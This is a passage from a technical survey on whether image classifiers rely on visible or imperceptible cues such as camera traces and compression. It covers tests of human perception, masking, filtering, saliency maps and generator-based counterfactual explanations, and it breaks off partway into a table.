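Ramos and colleagues tested whether image encoders can detect which make of camera took a photograph, using 356,459 pictures from Flickr that still had a record of the camera and its settings. To prevent the encoders from inferring the camera from the subject, they covered the central 95% of each picture and used different photographers for the training and test sets. The encoders could no longer recognise objects in the covered pictures. With nine makes of camera, guessing would be right 11% of the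 time. Every encoder that had learned by matching pictures with captions, as the widely used CLIP models do, was right more than 20% of the time, and some exceeded 30%. These scores are modest, but the encoders had only a thin border to work from. The best encoders did much better at recognising how software had processed a whole picture, choosing correctly among six levels of compression or three of sharpening over 80% of the time.

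Ramos and colleagues tested whether such traces also affect what an encoder does. They photographed each of 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, the encoder had to find the other photograph of the same subject among a set of pictures. One encoder was nearly perfect when the wrong pictures came from the same type of camera as the correct one. Its success rate fell below 85% when the wrong pictures came from the same type of camera as the given photograph, because it sometimes chose a different scene taken with a similar camera.

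This shows that the type of camera affects the result, but not that the relevant difference is invisible. Phones from 2018 or later and cameras from 2014 or earlier can differ in colour and sharpness in ways a viewer might notice. A second experiment controlled the difference better by applying different processing to otherwise identical files. Many encoders made more mistakes when pictures of the right class had different compression from the test picture and pictures of the wrong classes had the same compression. Ramos and colleagues describe these differences as often imperceptible, but the experiments didn't test whether people could see them, and the heavier levels of compression may well be visible.

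The recompression experiment by Stojnić and colleagues helps to explain why networks learn these traces. When compression setting was not linked to the class of object, the trained network could barely tell the settings apart. As they strengthened the link, it got better at this and also at recognising resizing and camera make, which they had not linked to anything. It had apparently learned to pick up faint pixel-level traces in general.

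They also measured how well each part of a network could identify the compression setting. In a network trained on the ordinary photographs, this ability rose over the first three of five blocks of layers and then declined. In a network trained with a strong link between setting and class, it kept rising through the last block. Both networks had the information in their early layers, but only the second kept it in the features it used to choose its answer.

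Camera settings had a similar effect. Stojnić and colleagues drew three sets of 6.4 million captioned web images. The link between subject and camera settings was weaker than usual in one set, typical in another and stronger than usual in the third. The type of camera interfered most with scene matching in networks trained on the set with the strongest link. Differences in how well the networks could identify the settings were less clear. These experiments did not involve classifying people, but they used links that arise from ordinary photography.

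Networks trained only on images from the generator Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same compression, were about as sensitive to compression and resizing as networks trained on real photographs. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the generator reproduces traces from its training data. If so, using generated portraits to eliminate differences between cameras may not work.

### What "imperceptible" means

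*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may fail to recognise non-robust features because their eyes are not sharp enough or because their minds cannot grasp a pattern spread over the whole image. The difference matters for a study because it affects what would help people detect the signal. Higher contrast could help with poor eyesight, but might do little for someone who sees every pixel and cannot combine them.

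| Degree | What would enable people to detect it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unnoticed | Someone pointing it out | Mascara in photographs of the iris |
| Learnable | Practice with labelled examples | Small differences between similar species of butterfly |
| Visible only when exaggerated | Raising the contrast, or enlarging the difference between two versions | The alterations in many adversarial examples |
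| Below detection | Nothing anyone has tried | Hard to establish, since another method could still work |

An unnoticed cue, such as the mascara, differs from an imperceptible signal because people can label it by eye once someone has named it.

Predicting sex from photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, shows how hard it can be to assign a signal a degree of imperceptibility. Neural networks can make this prediction, and eye specialists have no established sign of sex in these photographs. But doctors have little reason to look for one, because they normally know the patient's sex already, so the lack of a known sign is evidence only that the signal was unnoticed. People might be able to learn to see it if, for example, it consists of small differences in the shape or position of blood vessels. Or it might consist of many differences so slight that no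 single photograph looks male or female, although a weighted sum over the whole picture separates the two groups.

An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by training people on labelled photographs, with feedback, and then testing them on photographs of new patients. If they still failed, the experimenters could exaggerate the difference between the men's and women's photographs and try again. Success would show that people can perceive the signal, but it wouldn't show where the signal comes from. If the men and women in the data had attended different clinics, the participants might have learned to recognise differences between the clinics' cameras.

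There is some evidence that this kind of teaching works. *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion* (2025) uses an image generator to alter a picture step by step from one category towards another, so that learners can see what changes. The pictures include butterflies, black holes and retinas. According to a review of the work reproduced in *PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark for peer review assisted by language models, people who learned from these pictures distinguished the categories significantly better than people taught in other ways. Experts may still struggle to describe what they see, according to the same review. This evidence is second-hand, and a language model may have written part of the review, so it suggests only that the approach is promising.

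An imperceptible signal is easiest to exaggerate in an adversarial example, because the experimenter can subtract the original picture from the altered one and raise the contrast of the difference until a pattern is visible. This can't be done directly with a photograph of a retina, because nobody has a picture of the same eye with only the patient's sex changed. An image generator can approximate one, but it may change other things too.

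People can also respond to a signal without being able to say what it is. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed participants two altered copies of the same photograph, with no time limit. In one experiment, the photograph might show an omelette, with one copy altered to make networks rate it as more like a cat and the other to make them rate it as more like a truck. Participants chose the copy that looked more like a cat in some blocks of trials, and the copy that looked more like a truck in others. Both questions used the same pictures, so a general preference for the cleaner or sharper copy could not explain a consistent effect.

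In the mildest condition, no pixel changed by more than 2 levels on the scale from 0 to 255. The 389 participants chose the copy that matched the alteration 52% of the time. A neural network that was not used to make the alterations chose that copy 85.3% of the time. The effect on people was tiny but unlikely to be due to chance, and it grew with the size of the alterations. Even changes of 2 levels were therefore not strictly imperceptible to the group under these viewing conditions. We cannot tell from these choices whether anyone consciously noticed a difference.

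Participants in the study by Veerabadran and colleagues tended to prefer alterations that followed the edges in the photograph, which suggests that they picked up slight changes in shape. This complicates the result of Ilyas and colleagues, because the alterations in their training pictures may also have slightly influenced human viewers, though far too little to make a dog look like a cat.

Earlier studies disagreed about whether people and networks respond to the same things in adversarial images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could anticipate the labels machines would give many of them. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributed much of the agreement to educated guesses from features such as colour, and found that agreement fell almost to chance when the experiments controlled for the choice of images and the answer options. Many of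 the images in these studies looked plainly strange, such as patterns resembling television static. The 2023 experiments are better evidence about faint signals because their alterations were small and both copies showed the same scene.

### How many answers does a test of people need?

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people can see the signal a classifier uses to separate group A from group B. The researcher shows a participant one photograph from each group, asks which is from A, and repeats this with 100 new pairs. The share of correct choices estimates the participant's AUC, so the researcher can compare it directly with the classifier's AUC on the same photographs.

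Someone who guesses will get 50 right on average, but will often get a few more by luck. The usual standard is to reject guessing only if a guesser would score that high less than 5% of the time. A guesser gets 58 or more right 6.7% of the time and 59 or more right 4.4% of the time, so the participant needs at least 59.

Suppose instead that the participant can see something and is right 55% of the time in the long run. The expected score is 55, below the threshold of 59, and the chance of reaching the threshold is about 24%. The researcher would therefore find no significant evidence of a real ability about three times out of four. The table gives the same calculation for other levels of ability, along with the approximate number of choices needed for an 80% chance of detecting each one.

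| True share of correct choices | Chance of scoring at least 59 out of 100 | Choices needed for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 10% | 3,900 |
| 55% | 24% | 620 |
| 60% | 62% | 150 |

Nine times out of ten, a test of 100 choices would therefore fail to detect the 52% that Veerabadran and colleagues found. They detected it by combining many choices from hundreds of people. Answers from the same person or about the same picture are not fully independent, so the number of choices needed can be higher than the number in the table.

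Failing to beat chance is therefore weak evidence that a signal is imperceptible, even when radiologists fail to identify a patient's race from an X-ray. Reporting the range of true accuracy rates that fit the result is more informative. For example, a score of 54 out of 100 is not significantly better than guessing, but it is compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 64%. To rule out a rate of 52% or more, a researcher would need about 1,700 choices, with no more than half of them correct.

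If participants fail to find a signal, that result applies only to the conditions of the test. People who see a photograph for one second on a phone may miss something that they would find on a large screen with the contrast raised. In the fairest comparison, participants see the same pixels that the classifier receives, can enlarge the picture and adjust its contrast, and practise on labelled examples first, because the classifier was trained on thousands of them.

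## What do hiding, blurring and filtering an image show?

A test with human viewers can show whether people detect a signal, but not whether a classifier relies on it. To find that out, researchers usually alter the pictures to remove some kinds of information and keep others, then measure the classifier's accuracy again. They can do this in two ways, which test different things.

One way to use altered pictures is to test a trained classifier on them without retraining it. If its accuracy falls, it probably used something the alteration removed. The other way is to train a new classifier on the altered pictures, as Meister and colleagues did, which shows only what information a classifier can still use. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2023), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out that the retrained network is only a surrogate for the one under study.

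The common alterations differ in what they remove:

| Alteration | What it removes | What can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Masking or cropping out a region | The contents of that region | Signals elsewhere, and the shape of the mask |
| Keeping only a region | Everything outside it | Faint traces inside it, and its outline |
| Low-pass filter, or lower resolution | Fine detail | Large shapes, colour casts, dark corners |
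| High-pass filter | Broad areas of light and colour | Outlines, hair, fabric, faint fine patterns |
| Slight noise | Little, if a pattern covers many pixels | Nearly everything |
| Recompression | Much of the faintest detail | Visible content, and some earlier traces |
| Photographing a print or screen | The exact pixel pattern of the file | Visible content, colour casts, blur |

### Hiding part of the picture

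To mask a region, a program replaces its pixels with a flat colour, usually black or grey. If a classifier is just as accurate on the masked images, without retraining, it did not need that region. Masking everything else tests whether the region is enough on its own. A region can be enough without being needed, for example when the hair alone or the clothes alone would give the same answer.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, used both kinds of picture. They placed small images of clothing on photographic backgrounds and gave the networks a shortcut to the right label, which was a coloured square in the corner, the type of background or a colour cast over the whole image. They then tested the trained networks on the clothing alone and on the shortcut alone, and subtracted the second accuracy from the first, so a positive result means that the network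 did better with the clothing.

They also tried to correct the networks by training them on pictures of the clothing alone. This helped most with the squares and with backgrounds closely tied to the label. It helped less with the colour cast, because hiding the background doesn't remove a cast that also covers the clothing. The same is true of a camera pattern that runs across the frame, so cropping a portrait to the face removes most of the clothing and setting but leaves much of the pattern for classifier P.

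The mask's shape can also reveal what it hides, since a mask that follows the outline of a hat is hat-shaped. Meister and colleagues got a higher AUC for gender when they blacked out people with masks that followed their outlines than when they used rectangles. The outlines probably explain part of the difference, though the rectangles also covered more of the background.

Balasubramanian and Feizi designed a control for this problem. They masked the main object in photographs from ImageNet, then cut each mask into four pieces and moved the pieces to opposite corners. The broken mask has the same colour and about the same area as the intact one, but its shape no longer resembles the object. It also leaves parts of the object visible, so accuracy should be much higher with the broken mask. For sunglasses and obelisks under black or grey masks, the gap was unusually small, which suggests that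 the network recognised the outline. For T-shirts, accuracy was sometimes higher with the intact mask.

The mask's colour caused errors in the other direction. Under a black mask, the network often classified a prairie grouse as a black grouse, so its accuracy fell for a reason unrelated to how much it normally relied on the bird. Scattered square masks made such networks more likely to classify images as "maze" or "crossword".

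Balasubramanian and Feizi propose a remedy called layer masking, which applies the mask inside the network. At each layer, it discards the hidden part and fills a narrow border with averages of the neighbouring visible values, so that the mask does not create an artificial edge. With this method, a standard network stayed above 70% accuracy on ImageNet after they removed up to half of each picture in small squares. Training a network on pictures with grey patches also made it more tolerant of grey masks, but it still used the shape of the masks for some classes.

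Researchers can also have an image generator fill the hole with something plausible. The result looks natural, but the generator may put back what they removed. Balasubramanian and Feizi give the example of a dog's snout, and a generator might likewise paint a new hat if the shadow of a brim is still visible. For portraits, it is simpler to cover the top of every head with the same rectangle, with or without headwear. The shape of the mask then doesn't reveal who is wearing headwear, though a fall in accuracy could come from hiding hair or the forehead as well as headwear.

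### Separating coarse structure from fine detail

A filter can remove fine detail from the whole picture at once. The usual method relies on the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves of different widths and directions. For a greyscale image with M columns and N rows, where f(x, y) is the brightness at each pixel, the procedure is:

1. Calculate F(u, v) = Σ f(x, y) · e^(−2πi(ux/M + vy/N)), summing over all pixels. The size of F(u, v) gives the strength of the wave that repeats u times across the image and v times down it.
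2. Arrange these values so that the slowest waves are at the centre, and measure each one's distance D from the centre.
3. For a low-pass filter, keep the values with D up to a chosen radius r and set the others to zero. For a high-pass filter, do the reverse.
4. Apply the inverse transform to turn the remaining values back into an image.

For a colour image, researchers repeat the same steps for each colour channel. A sharp cut-off at r leaves ripples around edges, so some researchers use a Butterworth filter, which multiplies each value by 1/(1 + (D/r)^(2n)) and fades out gradually. A larger n makes the fade sharper. The high-pass version keeps some coarse structure in weakened form, which a network may be able to use.

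If a fixed classifier still works on high-pass pictures, fine detail is enough for it, but that detail may be as visible as zebra stripes or the outline of a hat. For example, a row of pixels crossing the edge of a dark hat against a bright wall might have brightness 50, 50, 50, 200, 200, 200. A crude high-pass filter subtracts from each pixel the average of itself and its two neighbours. The result is zero away from the edge, but −50 and +50 at the two pixels beside it, so the hat's outline remains as a thin double line. The same filter turns a faint pattern that alternates between 100 and 101 into one that alternates between −0.67 and +0.67. The filter therefore keeps both cues, and the outline is 75 times as strong as the faint pattern.

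A classifier's accuracy on blurred images doesn't prove that it relies on a visible cue. Blur preserves slight colour casts and the darkening that a lens causes in the corners, which people may not notice. A fall in accuracy after blurring is also ambiguous, because blur weakens visible details such as eyelashes and woven fabric as well as camera patterns.

The low and high frequencies of an image often both contain information about its label. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) reports on networks that had to identify which large collection a picture came from. Accuracy was high for both low-pass and high-pass pictures at most settings of r. The researchers had to adjust the high-pass pictures before printing them so that readers could make out the contents. A network doesn't require that adjustment, so a filtered picture that looks blank on the page may still contain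 plenty of information for it.

Removing one narrow band of waves at a time can miss the combined effect of several bands. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) compared an earlier method of this kind with a search for sets of frequencies that are enough to identify a class. On a ten-class version of ImageNet, the earlier method found strong frequency shortcuts for zebras and Siamese cats. The search for sets found them for four more classes, including frogs and airliners.

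Lowering the resolution works much like a low-pass filter if the software averages neighbouring pixels. If it keeps only every third pixel in each direction, a faint chessboard pattern becomes a smaller chessboard of the same strength, so it's worth checking which method the software uses.

A researcher can measure how much a filter damages an image before using it in a test. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues compared several filters on 800 photographs in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). A Gaussian blur left 31% of the high-frequency energy, and the brightness changes at edges matched the originals with a score of 0.58 out of 1. A bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but is designed to preserve edges, left 49% of the energy and scored 0.86. They chose the bilateral filter to test reliance on texture, because after a Gaussian blur they could not have told a loss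 of texture from a loss of shape.

### Noise, recompression and a photograph of a photograph

Random noise disturbs a region without hiding it. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, added noise to either the main object or its background and compared the effects on accuracy. They used about 5,000 test pictures in ten classes, with seven levels of noise and ten repetitions of each. All the networks had an accuracy above 90% on clean pictures, but some tolerated noise better than others, so the raw difference between accuracy with object noise and accuracy with background noise would have been hard to compare across networks.

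Their measure, relative foreground sensitivity, allows for this. If a is the accuracy with noise in the background, b the accuracy with noise on the object and m the average of the two, the measure is (a − b) divided by twice the smaller of m and 1 − m. For example, with a = 0.9 and b = 0.7, m is 0.8 and the result is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. Positive values mean that noise on the object lowered accuracy more than noise in the background, and the maximum is 1.

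Networks that performed equally well on clean pictures differed greatly on this measure. Among ResNets, a common family of networks, those trained to resist adversarial examples were much more sensitive to the background, relative to the object, than ordinarily trained ones. The results also varied by class. For ships, noise in the background reduced many networks' accuracy more than noise on the ship did, apparently because they were using water and coastlines.

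Adding noise to a region can fail to reveal that a network relies on it. As Balasubramanian and Feizi point out, noise tests how a network responds to a small disturbance, which the network can tolerate even while depending heavily on the region. A hat with slight noise is still recognizable as a hat, so H would stay at 80%.

Adding slight noise may not expose a faint pattern either. In the earlier chessboard example, the pattern was 20 times as large as the noise. Adding as much noise as the picture already has lowers that ratio only to 14. Lowering it to 2 would require added noise with a typical size of about 50 brightness levels out of 255, which anyone could see.

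Recompression removes faint detail more directly, because JPEG rounds the amount of each simple pattern in a block of pixels. If the rounding step is 10, an amount of 34 becomes 30 and an amount of 4 becomes 0. In a flat area, a chessboard pattern with a difference of one brightness level adds at most 4 to any amount, so this rounding would erase it. In a noisy area, the pattern sometimes changes which multiple of 10 an amount rounds to, so a classifier that combines many blocks might still detect traces of it.

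Giving every file the same final compression can still leave traces of earlier compression. Suppose one website stores an amount of 34 with a step of 6, which rounds it to 36. Recompressing with a step of 10 then gives 40, while the same amount from an uncompressed file gives 30. If A's and B's pictures came from different websites, a difference between them could survive recompression.

Photographing a print or a screen changes the image more than recompression does, because the new camera samples it with its own pixel grid and adds its own traces. If a classifier still scores 80% on the new photographs without retraining, it probably doesn't need the exact pixel pattern of the original files, though a colour cast or a difference in sharpness could still explain the score. The photographer has to use the same camera and lighting for both groups and mix the groups in random order, or the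 test will introduce a new confound. If accuracy falls, the cause could be glare or the fine grid of the screen, as well as the loss of the original pixel pattern. These conclusions about recompression and rephotographing follow from how files and cameras work, and a particular classifier could behave differently.

### When the altered pictures are simply unfamiliar

A classifier may lose accuracy on altered images only because it wasn't trained on images like them. Burgert and colleagues cut photographs into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces. One ResNet-50 kept 28% of its original accuracy, while another with the same design but a more modern training procedure kept 62%. Twenty people, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second, kept 76%. The better training probably accounts for most of the difference between the two networks, so a single network's loss of accuracy depends both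 on what it relied on and on how well its training prepared it for altered images.

Comparing the AUC with the accuracy can reveal that a change to the pictures has simply shifted all the classifier's scores. Suppose a blur lowers the score for "A" by the same amount in every picture, so much that the classifier always answers "B". With equal groups, accuracy drops to 50%. But the pictures are still ranked in the same order, so the AUC is unchanged, and the classifier can still separate the groups if the developer moves the cutoff between "A" and "B". Counting how often the classifier gives each answer is another quick check.

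Some researchers refit only the network's last layer on the altered pictures and keep the rest fixed. Moayeri and colleagues did this after turning backgrounds grey. With a new last layer, only the transformers, a newer type of network, classified the objects about as well as before. For the other networks, at least part of the loss came from earlier layers. These networks may have relied on the background, or the grey may have disturbed how they processed the object next to it, and refitting can't distinguish between those explanations.

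If a filter reduces people to guessing while a fixed classifier still does well on the same pictures, the classifier is using something in them that people did not detect. Provided that the human test is large enough, this is better evidence of an imperceptible signal than the classifier's score alone. However, the classifier may not rely on the same thing in unfiltered pictures, where easier cues are available.

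### Changing the visible cue and the faint signal separately

Hiding, blurring and filtering usually affect visible and faint cues together. A two-way test changes the visible cues while keeping the faint ones, and vice versa. The figures here are calculated from the rules of the invented classifiers H, P and C, and are not published results. Classifier C uses headwear and the camera pattern equally.

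Suppose an editing program removes the headwear from all 1,000 photographs. With no headwear to detect, H labels every photograph "B" and scores 50%. If the program leaves the camera pattern intact, P still scores 80% and the two classifiers are easy to tell apart. But editing programs often recalculate every pixel, which may erase the pattern. If so, P also labels every photograph "B" and scores 50%, so the test can't distinguish it from a headwear classifier.

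A sham edit with the same program resolves the ambiguity:

| Photographs | H (headwear) | P (camera pattern) | C (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Headwear removed, pattern intact | 50% | 80% | 65% |
| Headwear removed, pattern erased | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Sham edit, pattern erased | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| Headwear swapped, pattern erased | 20% | 50% | 35% |

Comparing the original photographs with the sham edits shows the effect of the software. The sham edits and the full edits have both been through the software, so comparing them shows the effect of headwear, which is a fall of 30 points for H, none for P and 15 for C.

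The last row of the table gives the result of adding headwear to everyone who had none and removing it from everyone who had it. This is a more demanding test than removal alone, because H now gets 800 of the 1,000 photographs wrong. If odd-looking pictures were only confusing H, its accuracy should drift towards 50%, so 20% is hard to explain unless H relies on headwear.

The sham has to match the real edit closely. If the real edit repaints the top of the head, a sham that only opens and saves the file changes too little. A better sham would repaint the same area with what was already there, whether a hat or a bare head. People should also compare the sham edits with the originals, because the software may have altered something visible. If P falls to 50%, the test shows only that P relies on something the software destroys, which could be a camera pattern or faint detail in the skin.

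### Saliency maps show where, but not what

All these tests require the researcher to decide what to alter. A saliency map seems to avoid this choice. It is a heat map of the pixels that contributed to a prediction, according to an explanation method. The simplest method calculates, for each pixel, how much the classifier's score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM, another common method, weights each of the network's coarse feature maps by its influence on the score, adds them up and enlarges the result to fit the image, which produces a blurry highlighted area.

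If a heatmap highlights the top of a head, the classifier may have responded to a hat, the hairline, shiny skin or compression traces along an edge. Heatmaps work best when the researcher already suspects a cue that occupies a distinct part of the image. *ViG-Bias* (2024) examined models that had learned a false link with blond hair from celebrity portraits. The Grad-CAM heat tended to overlap with the hair, as the researchers expected. But the same overlap could appear in a model that relied on hair length, and the researchers identified colour as the cue from their knowledge of the training data.

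For P, the map might be evenly warm because the pattern covers the whole image. Or it might be hottest where the pattern is easiest to detect, such as on a smooth forehead or a plain wall, and the viewer would think the forehead or wall mattered rather than the pattern.

Maps can also miss differences in what networks use. Moayeri and colleagues measured how well Grad-CAM heat overlapped with the main object and found similar averages across networks that differed greatly in their sensitivity to background noise.

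Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether such maps would help someone who doesn't know what to look for. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted a signal (a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background) in the training pictures of one class. They called a network faulty if adding the signal to other pictures made the network switch to that class more than 85% of the time, and normal if this happened less than 10% of the time for every signal.

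When the pictures contained the tag, the faulty networks' maps did highlight it. On a scale where 1 means identical, their similarity to a perfect map of the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81 for hand X-rays, depending on the method. The normal networks did not rely on the tag, but their maps still scored from 0.46 to 0.61, so a viewer could easily have raised a false alarm. When the faulty networks relied on a blurred background instead, all the methods struggled to show it.

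People can see a blurred background once someone points it out, so the blur that Adebayo and colleagues call "non-visible" is better described as unnoticed. Their result is therefore a reason to be cautious about signals that are harder to see, but it does not test them directly.

They also measured how similar the maps of faulty and normal networks were on pictures without any planted signal, and concluded that the maps would not alert a user. This evidence is less convincing, because the maps did differ for three of the four methods. Their similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak on the researchers' own scale. Still, a user with only one network has nothing to compare its map with.

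The study of users is more telling. Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Adebayo and colleagues warned some of them about possible false signals and did not warn the others. The table gives the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning |
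|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Saliency maps made people a little more wary of the faulty classifiers, but people typically answered at the midpoint of the scale rather than rejecting them. Only people who had both a warning and scores for named concepts rejected a faulty classifier, and those scores help only if someone has thought to include the right concept.

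Later work mostly supports the warning about unknown signals, though much of it again uses visible marks that the researchers planted. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep by a patch added to the training pictures, then often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM could not show why, because the patch was absent from the test picture, and the researchers had to trace the error back to the training data. Dembinsky and colleagues trained networks to produce heat maps that fell on the right object. On average, this moved up to 14 percentage points more of the heat onto the object but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. A sensible-looking map is therefore poor evidence that a network has stopped using a shortcut.

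*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,150 people had to predict a classifier's answers. Some received a misleading map, which showed whatever stands out to the eye and had nothing to do with the classifier. They predicted its answers less well than people who received no explanation.

The main objection to the pessimistic view is that the maps may contain more information than people can read from them. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply to Adebayo and colleagues, measured how much explanations differed between faulty and normal networks. It found that they held substantial information about whether a network was faulty, often in a form that users could not see. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) applies a similar idea to medical scans, where networks can predict a patient's sex from features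 that people cannot identify. A program compares maps across a whole dataset and picks out regions that may be linked to such an attribute. Viewers no longer have to spot the cue themselves, but someone still has to work out what in the region the classifier used.

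## Can the deciding attribute be made visible or put into words?

A counterfactual image is a picture altered to show which change would affect a classifier's output. It can reveal whether the classifier responded to lashes, skin or makeup, which a heat map over an eyelid cannot. If the output rises as the eyeliner gets thicker and the rest of the picture stays the same, the classifier uses eyeliner. In the experiments with beards and lipstick, the researchers chose every change beforehand. Other methods use an image generator to search for changes that nobody has thought to test.

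### Changing one setting of an image generator

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, applied a method of this kind, called StylEx, to eight medical prediction tasks. Most of the researchers worked at Google. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a classifier and check on new images that it can do the task.
2. Train an image generator on the same images. One network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the generator turns the numbers back into a picture. The training penalises copies that look artificial, copies that differ from the original, and copies that get a different output from the classifier.
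3. Change one of the generator's internal settings at a time and record how the classifier's output changes.
4. Show pictures from before and after the most influential changes to a panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists.

Unlike an ordinary generator, StylEx is penalized during training when its image changes the classifier's output. An ordinary generator might leave out a detail that looks unimportant, such as a thin blood vessel. If the classifier relies on that vessel, leaving it out changes the output, so the penalty pushes StylEx to keep it.

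The generators had 5,952 settings. Lang and colleagues skipped the first 2,048, which tended to produce coarse and often unrealistic changes. They shifted each of the others up and down by four times its standard deviation, a measure of how much it normally varies between images, and counted the images in which the predicted probability changed by more than 0.15, for example from 0.30 to 0.46. They kept a setting if the change occurred in more than about 10% of the images in each class, or about 20% in one class, and if the setting moved the prediction in a consistent direction. This left between three and nine settings for each task.

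### Eyeliner and blood vessels

Three of the tasks used photographs of the outside of the eye, taken in a Los Angeles screening programme for people with diabetes. One task was to predict whether a patient's haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, was below 11 grams per decilitre. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.791.

Thicker, denser eyeliner on the upper lid raised the classifier's predicted chance of low haemoglobin. Lang and colleagues had also trained the classifier to predict sex and whether the patient was over 60, and thicker eyeliner raised the predicted chance that the patient was female. The panel attributed the link between eyeliner and low haemoglobin to sex and age, since low haemoglobin is common among women of reproductive age and women are more likely to wear eyeliner.

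Fainter vessels in the conjunctiva, the thin membrane over the white of the eye, also raised the predicted chance of low haemoglobin. This matches known physiology, since doctors use a pale conjunctiva as a sign of anaemia. The classifier therefore used both a social cue and a bodily signal, much as the invented classifier C used both headwear and a camera pattern.

The panel reviewed two changes for each of the three tasks:

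| Prediction | Change that raised it | The panel's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low haemoglobin | Thicker, denser eyeliner | Makeup and low haemoglobin are both linked to sex and age |
| Low haemoglobin | Fainter conjunctival vessels | A known sign of anaemia |
| High blood sugar over recent months | Paler eyelid margins | Possibly a disease of the glands in the eyelid, which is more common with diabetes |
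| High blood sugar over recent months | A thinner pale ring around the cornea | Older patients, who more often have the ring, were healthier in this programme |
| Cataract | Cloudy spokes reaching further into the lens | A known sign of cataract |
| Cataract | A dimmer red reflection from the retina | A known effect of a cloudy lens |

The cataract results are a useful check on the method, because doctors already knew what it should find. The eyeliner result is good evidence that the classifier responds to eyeliner, but the idea that sex and age explain this remains a hypothesis. The panel suggested repeating the analysis separately by sex. If eyeliner were still associated with low haemoglobin among women, sex could not be the whole explanation.

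The part about age is also less certain than the part about sex. The median age in the collection was 57.8, so women of reproductive age must have been a minority. The link with sex doesn't depend on this group because, as the panel's medical expert pointed out, women have lower haemoglobin than men on average.

Experts can easily explain a result after the fact, as they did with the pale ring around the cornea. Before they knew the direction of the effect, the medical experts expected a thicker ring to go with higher blood sugar, because both tend to increase with age. When the result was the opposite, they proposed that the programme had referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remained were relatively healthy. Lang and colleagues checked this explanation against plots of blood sugar and eye disease by age, which supported it. Without such a check, a plausible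 explanation is weak evidence, because the experts had one for either direction.

StylEx also partly explained how networks predict sex from the retina. Making the blood vessels in the choroid, the layer behind the retina, more visible raised the predicted chance that the patient was male. Earlier research had suggested the opposite, so the panel suspected that the men and women in this collection differed in short-sightedness or in the pigment at the back of the eye. Part of the signal is therefore visible when exaggerated, but its cause is unknown. The panel reviewed only one of the six changes that passed for this task, so the classifier may also have used others.

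The method can also expose traces of how an image was taken, at least when those traces are visible. The classifier was more likely to label darker chest X-rays "abnormal". The panel suggested that hospitals use portable bedside machines for sicker patients, and that these machines produce more uneven exposures.

### What the panel did not see, or could not describe

Across the eight tasks, 42 changes passed the automatic filter and the panel reviewed 15 in detail. One expert in each field chose these, partly on whether a change was visible and seemed physiologically plausible. This was a sensible use of the panel's limited time, but it favoured visible changes with a medical explanation, so the 15 can't be used to estimate what share of a classifier's important signals people can see.

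Lang and colleagues admit that experts could see some of the changes in an animation but could not clearly describe or explain them. These signals fall between a visible cue such as eyeliner and an imperceptible camera pattern, because people can detect them when they are exaggerated but have no name for them.

The filter could also miss a signal made of many weak parts. Suppose a classifier predicts sex from 20 small differences in the retina, each controlled by a separate generator setting that moves the prediction by 0.05. Together they could reverse the prediction, but none would pass the threshold of 0.15. A change of four standard deviations partly compensates by making weak effects larger. However, it also produces pictures unlike most real ones, and a classifier may respond to those differently than to ordinary photographs.

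### Counterfactuals from diffusion models

Most newer methods use a diffusion model, which learns to generate a picture by removing random noise step by step. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) defines the usual goal as finding an altered image x̃ that minimises the distance d(x, x̃) from the original x. The classifier's score f(x̃) must fall below zero, so that its answer flips, and x̃ must belong to M, the set of realistic images. Many methods keep x̃ realistic by passing it through the diffusion model at each step, which suppresses changes that rarely occur in real pictures.

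An altered picture can flip a classifier's answer without explaining anything, as adversarial examples do, so researchers need other scores too. Bender and colleagues use five main ones:

- The **flip rate** is the share of attempts that change the classifier's answer.
- The **non-adversarial rate** is the share of those flips that also flip a second network, which the researchers train from a new random start to imitate the first.
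- **Sparsity** measures how far one attribute dominates the change. It is 1 minus the average change in the other attributes divided by the largest change. If hair colour changes by 1 and the other attributes by 0.1 on average, sparsity is 0.9.
- **Diversity** measures how much two counterfactuals for the same picture differ in the attributes they change.
- **Gain** is the share of the classifier's errors that disappear after someone uses the counterfactuals to correct its training data. If accuracy rises from 60% to 88%, the errors fall from 40% to 12%, a gain of 70%.

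To test explainers on a known shortcut, they added a copyright tag to celebrity portraits so that it varied with smiling, and trained a classifier to detect smiles. They compared three earlier methods with their own, called SCE:

| Method | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Gain |
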